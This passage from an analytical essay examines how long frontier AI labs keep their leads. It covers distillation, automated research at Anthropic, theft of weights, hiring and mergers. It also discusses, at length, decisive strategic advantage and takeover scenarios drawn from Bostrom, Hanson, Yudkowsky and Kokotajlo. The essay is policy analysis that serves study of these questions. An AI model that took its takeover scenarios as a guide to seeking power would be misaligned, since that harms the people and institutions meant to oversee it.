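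Ho doubts that followers invent faster. A shortage of chips does push a lab to economise, and DeepSeek produced several important methods, including GRPO, a technique for reinforcement learning. A lab with smaller training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails. But it can run fewer experiments, and some methods help more at large scale. Leading labs can also pay more, with junior researchers earning about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho notes that companies with plenty of compute developed most of the major advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models.

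Reproducing the leaders' methods is easier, but it seldom closes the gap completely. RoseTTAFold, the academic system that came close to AlphaFold 2 within seven months, scored 80 percent on a measure of protein structure prediction where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, though its small team may have used about half as much compute. Ho also points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They would not need so many experiments if they could learn the best methods by reading or hearing about them. Leaders also copy followers, especially when followers publish their work.

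Ho thinks distillation is the most promising of the three. The follower sends the leader's model many questions or tasks and trains its own model on the answers. In the original, stricter sense of distillation, the student model also learns the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, but the leader can easily withhold these. Training on answers takes little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to distill R1 into smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and Ho calculates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens.

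The gains from distillation are hard to measure. On a set of mathematics problems, models distilled from R1 did as well as ordinary models might have done with hundreds of times more pretraining compute, but on a test of graduate-level science the saving was only several-fold. Small distilled models also lost much of R1's ability. R1 solved 79.8 percent of problems from a mathematics competition, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 percent. Ho guesses that distillation makes a follower several times more efficient across a broad range of tasks, but not ten times.

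That guess fits the size of the lag quite well. By the earlier formula, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and equal efficiency would be 15.4 months behind if efficiency grows sixfold a year. If distillation makes the follower four times as efficient, its disadvantage shrinks to 2.5-fold and the lag to 6.1 months.

### Copying the product without the ability to make it

A leading model's answers show what good answers look like, but not which data the lab discarded, which experiments failed, how engineers kept the training run stable or how the lab chose its reinforcement learning tasks. Suppose the leader spends a year building 10,000 programming tasks and teaching its model to solve them by trial and error. A rival can collect the model's solutions in a few weeks and train its own model to imitate them. If the leader then develops a better model, the rival has to collect new solutions,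 because it has not learned how to make the tasks or run the training.

Distillation therefore works like buying a competitor's car and copying its parts. It can keep the gap between products small for years without reducing the difference in know-how. Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. The follower also depends on the leader being willing to sell access. If the leader kept its best model private or sold it only to trusted customers, the follower would have nothing new to imitate.

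Ho warns that distilled models may suit particular benchmarks, so if followers rely heavily on distillation, we would expect them to do better on familiar tests than on private or unusual ones. The longer lag on private benchmarks is consistent with this, but it is not strong evidence of distillation, because a developer can also get high public scores by training its models for the tests, without copying anyone.

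Followers can still use distillation to build real ability. It saves compute for their own experiments, and a distilled model is a better starting point for reinforcement learning than a weak one. Ho, citing Nathan Lambert, thinks a lab needs to do its own reinforcement learning to produce strong reasoning across many kinds of task. A follower that does this work acquires know-how of its own. DeepSeek's contributions to reinforcement learning suggest that a follower can both imitate and invent, as did many manufacturers that began by copying foreign products.

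The leaders may also have an advantage that outsiders can't copy through distillation. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from users. A company doesn't automatically see how people use its model when they run it on their own computers. This advantage would come partly from having many customers.

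### How automated research could widen the lead

A lab with the best model can use it to develop the next one. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its value. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

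By August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading a task means doing most of it from general instructions while people supervise. People were still involved in every category of work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. One copy of Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and another rated how automated it was. The ratings may therefore reflect Claude's errors, although the change over six months is large.

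These figures don't translate directly into faster progress. If the work Claude led took people no time, and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. Experiments also need chips, however quickly someone writes the code for them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold figure and guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the speed of AI progress. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in January 2026 that existing evidence was not good enough to forecast how automated research would develop.

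Whether AI lengthens the lead depends on how much more it speeds up the leader's research than its rivals'. Suppose efficiency normally grows sixfold a year and the leader is twice as efficient as its rival. If AI doubles the speed of research at both labs, the leader stays twice as efficient, but the rival needs 2.3 months instead of 4.6 to reach the leader's present position. If AI doubles the leader's speed but makes the rival only 1.5 times as fast, the lead first falls to 3.1 months because the rival is faster, then grows to 7.1 months over the next year. Automation can therefore shorten or lengthen a lead measured in months, but each month of lead represents more progress when research is faster.

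The leader benefits more if it can use its best model before anyone else. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had Mythos Preview before outside customers did. The advantage is small if the lab sells the model a few weeks later, because rivals can then use it too, but larger if the lab keeps the model private for a long time or has many more chips to run copies on. Ho expects such gains to become important within a few years and thinks they could widen the gap between labs with different amounts of compute, even if the ratio of their compute stays the same. The lead would then come from compute and early access, and a lab with unremarkable routines could hold it.

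Human judgement may limit the effect for now. Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. It tested this using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. Given only the work up to that point, Claude Opus 4.5 suggested a better next step than the researcher's 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. Because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. They do suggest that models are beginning to acquire a skill that used to distinguish one lab's staff from another's.

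### How automated research could make know-how easier to copy

Routines are hard to copy because people carry them out. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) argues that this would change in a company whose workers and managers were all AIs. A company could copy its best engineer thousands of times, with all of that engineer's judgement and tacit knowledge. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together and assign a copy to each project. Human companies struggle to reproduce their culture even at a second site, as General Motors found when it tried to spread what it had learned at NUMMI.

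Patel gave only a 25 percent chance that the essay was roughly right about how such firms would work, and it describes AIs that can do nearly anything a person can. A weaker version of its argument already applies to today's labs. When an AI agent runs an experiment, its instructions are text, its abilities are in the model's weights, and its log can preserve every command and result, whereas a human researcher may forget to record why an experiment failed, or prefer not to. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, so a large part of the company's daily work now leaves a detailed record.

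By the three earlier tests, such know-how is closer to a secret than to organizational capital. It is written down, one person could carry it out on a disk, and it would work at another company that had enough chips and could reproduce the software the agents use. A thief who took only the instructions would gain less, because they may work badly with a weaker model. The weights, instructions, logs and tools are complements, so a rival would want all of them.

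A leader whose know-how is held in AI agents can copy its best ones immediately and legally, while rivals have to steal them, buy access or develop their own. Dwarkesh expects intellectual property and data to protect firms once labour is easy to copy. He gives the example that General Motors could hire any number of Tesla's engineers without getting Tesla's self-driving software or the driving records behind it. Automation could therefore help a lead last longer if the leader's security holds, but make it much easier to lose if security fails.

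Some know-how will remain with people as long as they choose the goals and check the results, but automation may weaken it. *When AI builds itself* quotes an Anthropic employee who said that colleagues used to help each other with small tasks, which made them aware of each other and left them owing favours. Asking Claude is faster and leaves no favour owed, but each request is one fewer occasion to work with a colleague. If relational contracts depend on such occasions, a lab could become more productive while losing some of the trust that made its staff hard to replace.

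Rivals may eventually be able to buy some of a leading lab's research skill instead of stealing it. Distillation now transfers a model's answers but not the ability to make the model, though that distinction weakens as models get better at AI research. If a lab sold a model trained on its own research work, customers could ask the model which experiment to run next or why a training run had failed. They would still need chips, and they would not see the lab's private results. Even so, the lab would have to choose between the revenue from selling its best model for research and the advantage of being the only company that could use it.

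## What theft, hiring and mergers could equalise

A rival can try to get the leader's know-how rather than wait to build its own. The table compares the main ways of doing this when the lead rests on discrete secrets and when it rests on organizational capital, assuming the rival has enough chips and competent engineers.

| Route | If the lead rests on discrete secrets | If the lead rests on organizational capital |
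|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The current model, but few of the secrets behind it | The current model, but not the ability to make the next one |
| Stolen code and documents | Parity after about one training run | Part of the gap closes, then reopens as the files go out of date |
| One hired researcher | Parity, if the recruit knows the main secrets | One good employee, who needs time to adjust |
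| A hired team | Little more than one well-informed recruit | A working part of the leader's organisation |
| Published papers | Parity for every lab that reads them | Better ideas, but the same difficulty in using them |
| Merger or joint project | Each side learns the other's secrets at once | A gain only if the teams stay intact |

### Theft and hiring

Stealing weights gives the fastest gain on either view, but the gain is temporary. Suppose a lab is six months behind and steals the leader's newest model. It catches up that day, but its own methods are still six months behind. Six months later its own models are as good as the stolen one, and the theft no longer helps. A thief that took a new model every four months would be only two months behind on average, so a spy who stays in place would help much more than a single theft. The thief would also gain more if the stolen model could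 do much of the work of AI research.

Code and documents could help a rival for longer. If a leader is four times as efficient as its rival and efficiency grows sixfold a year, its lead is 9.3 months. Suppose a factor of two comes from methods in the lab's files and another from how its staff work together. A rival that copied the files and could use them would still be 4.6 months behind.

A follower may need more than detailed information. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. Much of that time probably went into producing uranium and plutonium, so the delay is weak evidence about how much know-how mattered. Similarly, a thief with a leading AI lab's training code could have too few chips to run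 it.

One recruit can bring a lot of information. In Buck and Anders's essay, Buck guesses that a technical employee knows more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't, even though labs restrict some information internally. But if the lead depends on teams or routines, the studies of analysts and surgeons suggest that the same recruit would achieve less at first than in the old job. Every lab can read a published paper, so a follower that learns from it gains on the lab that published it but not on other followers.

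### What a merger would keep or destroy

A merger brings in a whole organisation, so it might transfer know-how that theft or hiring can't. *Acquisitions, Productivity, and Profitability* (Braguinsky, Ohyama and colleagues, 2015) studies Japanese cotton spinning, where firms made 73 acquisitions involving 95 mills between 1898 and 1920. The records give each mill's inputs and output in physical units, so high prices can't be mistaken for efficiency.

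The mills that changed hands had newer machines than the buyers' mills and were about as productive when running. But in the years before the sale they earned 5.3 percent on capital, compared with 10.4 percent at the buyers' mills. They used less of their capacity and had more trouble selling their yarn. Unsold stock and unpaid bills came to 7.8 percent of their output, compared with 3.3 percent for the buyers.

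After a sale, the mills' physical productivity was about 4.5 percent higher in the first three years and more than 13 percent higher after that. Their return on capital rose by about six percentage points at first and nine in the longer run. The share of output that was unsold or unpaid for fell by about 60 percent within three years. Prices hardly changed, so the buyers did not achieve this by charging more.

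Braguinsky and colleagues think the firms that bought others were better at managing demand. When sales were slow, the big trading houses bought from producers they knew and trusted, so a mill with good connections could keep running. Firms with a prominent trader on the board or among their main shareholders were more productive and more likely to buy other firms later. Technical skill mattered too. Only 18 of 76 firms had a formally educated engineer in charge in 1898, but these included the five most active buyers.

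So a buyer could extend its know-how, including the benefit of its relationships, to a factory that others had built and run. But firms did not choose their targets at random, and Braguinsky and colleagues warn against attributing all of the improvement to the purchase. They also couldn't observe how managers spent their time, so the gains may have come from the buyers' practices or from particular managers.

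The closest parallel in AI would be a well-run lab that bought a struggling one for its data centres. Japanese cotton firms often bought existing mills because imported machines took almost 22 months to arrive, and a lab short of chips might do the same. But such a purchase would widen the leader's advantage over everyone else. The five most active buyers owned a quarter of the cotton industry's capacity at the start of the period and half by the end.

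A government that forced two leading labs to merge would have a harder task. The Japanese buyers chose what to buy, took clear control and could leave each mill running where it was. Two leading labs would have different code and habits, and neither would obviously be in charge. The combined project would keep the chips, the weights, the files and, at first, the staff. It could lose the working relationships if many people left or were moved to new managers whose promises they had no reason to trust yet.

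A rough calculation shows how much disruption such a project could withstand. Suppose the two labs have equal compute and are equally efficient. Pooling their chips doubles the compute for a training run, which is worth 4.6 months of progress if efficiency grows sixfold a year. Suppose each lab also learns four secrets from the other, and each secret cuts the compute it needs by a tenth. That adds 2.8 months, for a total of 7.4. The project would then stay ahead of where either lab would have been alone unless the merger cut its efficiency to a third or less.

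A government could reduce the risk by pooling chips and research results but leaving the teams as they are. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2008 that AI developers who worried about a rival succeeding first could exchange shares, so that each would profit from another's success. This even lighter arrangement would share the money without moving any know-how, but the winner would still control the technology.

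### Whether one lab could pull far ahead

These routes matter most if a lab could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he argued that a lead of months might be enough. Whether it is depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which he calls the takeoff. He thought a takeoff of days, months or a few years was more likely than one of decades. A lab with a four-month lead would finish a two-week takeoff before its nearest rival had started, but in a five-year takeoff the two labs would be improving at the same time for nearly the whole period.

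In a 2008 debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson had already argued that a sudden leap by one project was unlikely. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of a "fast, local increase in capability" within weeks or hours. Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that a single program would go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10 percent.

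Hanson's argument distinguishes an AI system's architecture, its overall design, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add or replace. He expected most improvement to come from accumulating content. If many developers followed common standards and shared content, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but any one project would struggle to get far ahead. Developers starting from scratch would rarely beat a group that shared its improvements, and leaks would further limit inequality between projects.

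In a later post, *How different AGI software*, Hanson added that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances and only a few large ones. A secretive team can do well with one product, but an AI that could do nearly every kind of mental work would need a range of skills more like a whole nation's. He said data on AI projects with unusually large and general advances could change his mind.

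Yudkowsky replied that AI systems with different designs could not easily exchange what they had learned. If two such systems learned about apples, they would in effect store the knowledge in different languages. He also thought that self-improvement would be unlike all earlier growth, because people have invented better and better tools with much the same brains, whereas an AI could improve the abilities it uses to make improvements.

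Hanson was closer to the truth about sharing, since distillation now works even between models with different designs. But AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records that he expected human-level AI to take at least a century, which now looks far too long. In their 2008 arguments, neither man gave much weight to compute, which has strongly affected who can compete.

A simple model shows why the size of each advance matters. Suppose two equally good labs each make N advances a year on average, all of the same size, at random times, and keep them private. After a year, luck alone will typically have put them

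12 × √(2/N) months

apart, measured as one standard deviation. If a year's progress comes in four big steps, that is 8.5 months. If it comes in 100 small ones, it is only 1.7 months. A lab with better routines can still pull ahead when the steps are small, but it does so gradually. If it makes advances 25 percent faster than its rival, it gains three months a year for as long as nothing spreads.

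Diffuse know-how may increase the danger that one lab will dominate, because rivals can't take it in a single theft and a lead built on it may last. But it also reduces that danger, because it consists of many small improvements that take time to build up and are unlikely to produce a huge lead overnight. If leads depended on a few big secrets, a lab could suddenly jump further ahead, but it could also lose its advantage suddenly.

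### When a modest lead could become decisive

Kokotajlo argues that a leading project may not need to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to extend its lead, because its rivals keep secrets from each other too. This answers the common objection that no single project can innovate that fast. Suppose the leader makes 12 innovations a month, each of four rivals makes 10, and no two are the same. Each lab publishes half and keeps half. All five can use the published ideas, but the leader also gains six private ones a month and each rival only five. The leader's advantage over each rival therefore grows by one innovation a month, even though the rivals together make 40. If the four rivals shared everything with each other and stopped publishing, each would gain at least 40 a month and the leader only 12.

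The leader's position depends on whether its rivals can combine. Kokotajlo thinks this would be hard, because AI progress depends heavily on talented people talking face to face. Organizational capital strengthens his point, since four labs could exchange secrets in a week but would need much longer to learn to work well together.

Kokotajlo also argues that a short lead is worth more when progress is fast. He thinks a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered it. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is 0.3 to 3 years. Even then, he gives at least a 30 percent chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage. His scenario ends with a six-month lead, which he compares to 15 to 150 years of the earlier era. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years, which falls short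 of his 30-year standard over much of the range.

A lead of a few months is most dangerous if the leader's research speeds up well before its rivals' does. Suppose a lab finds a way to do research ten times as fast, and its nearest rival finds the same method four months later. At today's pace, four months of progress makes training about 1.8 times as efficient. At ten times the pace, the leader would make 40 months of progress in that time, which would make training about 390 times as efficient. The real gain would probably be much smaller, because experiments and training runs would still take chips and time.

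The leader would also have to withhold its best model, or rivals could use it to speed up their own research. Buck and Anders expect that a company confident of its lead would feel less pressure to release models, and that gossip between labs might stop. Outsiders could then underestimate the lead just when it was growing fastest.

Finally, the lab would have to turn a better model into power over other people. Aschenbrenner asserts in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. But new weapons and factories take time to build, even with excellent designs. Hanson thought a takeover was less of a concern where manufacturing depends on many places and surveillance is strong. Other governments that foresaw the advantage could sabotage the project, or even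 go to war to stop it. A decisive lead is therefore possible without any great secret, but only with a combination of faster research, good security, slow rivals and quick practical use.

### What a lab should guard

Labs should strongly protect their weights whatever the source of their lead, but the source affects what else they should guard. If a lead rests on discrete secrets, a lab should limit who knows the most valuable ones and worry about what a departing researcher could explain in an hour. If it rests on organizational capital, losing a whole team is a greater threat than losing a document, so treating staff well is partly a security measure.

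If chips matter most, a government may do more by controlling their sale. At the CFR event, Amodei called export controls on chips the most important policy for American national security. He argued that better methods don't make chips less valuable, because a developer with more chips can use the same methods to make a better model. Aschenbrenner instead put protecting algorithms first. The two policies support each other, since a country with fewer chips gains less from a stolen method.

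Secrecy still matters when labs differ in organizational capital, because a secret is worth most to a company that already knows how to use it. A weak lab might waste months on a stolen training method, while another frontier lab could use it in its next model. Those frontier labs are also the competitors most likely to overtake the leader. Even delaying them by a few weeks could matter a lot if research became much faster.

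But the compartments that protect secrets can also slow a lab down. Suppose they make its research 10 percent slower, so it loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If keeping one secret from a rival is worth about three weeks, as in the earlier example of a $100 million secret, the compartments must protect two such secrets a year to be worthwhile. A lab may also misjudge which of its ideas are secret. Buck has heard that OpenAI kept quiet about the method behind its reasoning models but wrongly assumed the other companies already knew it.
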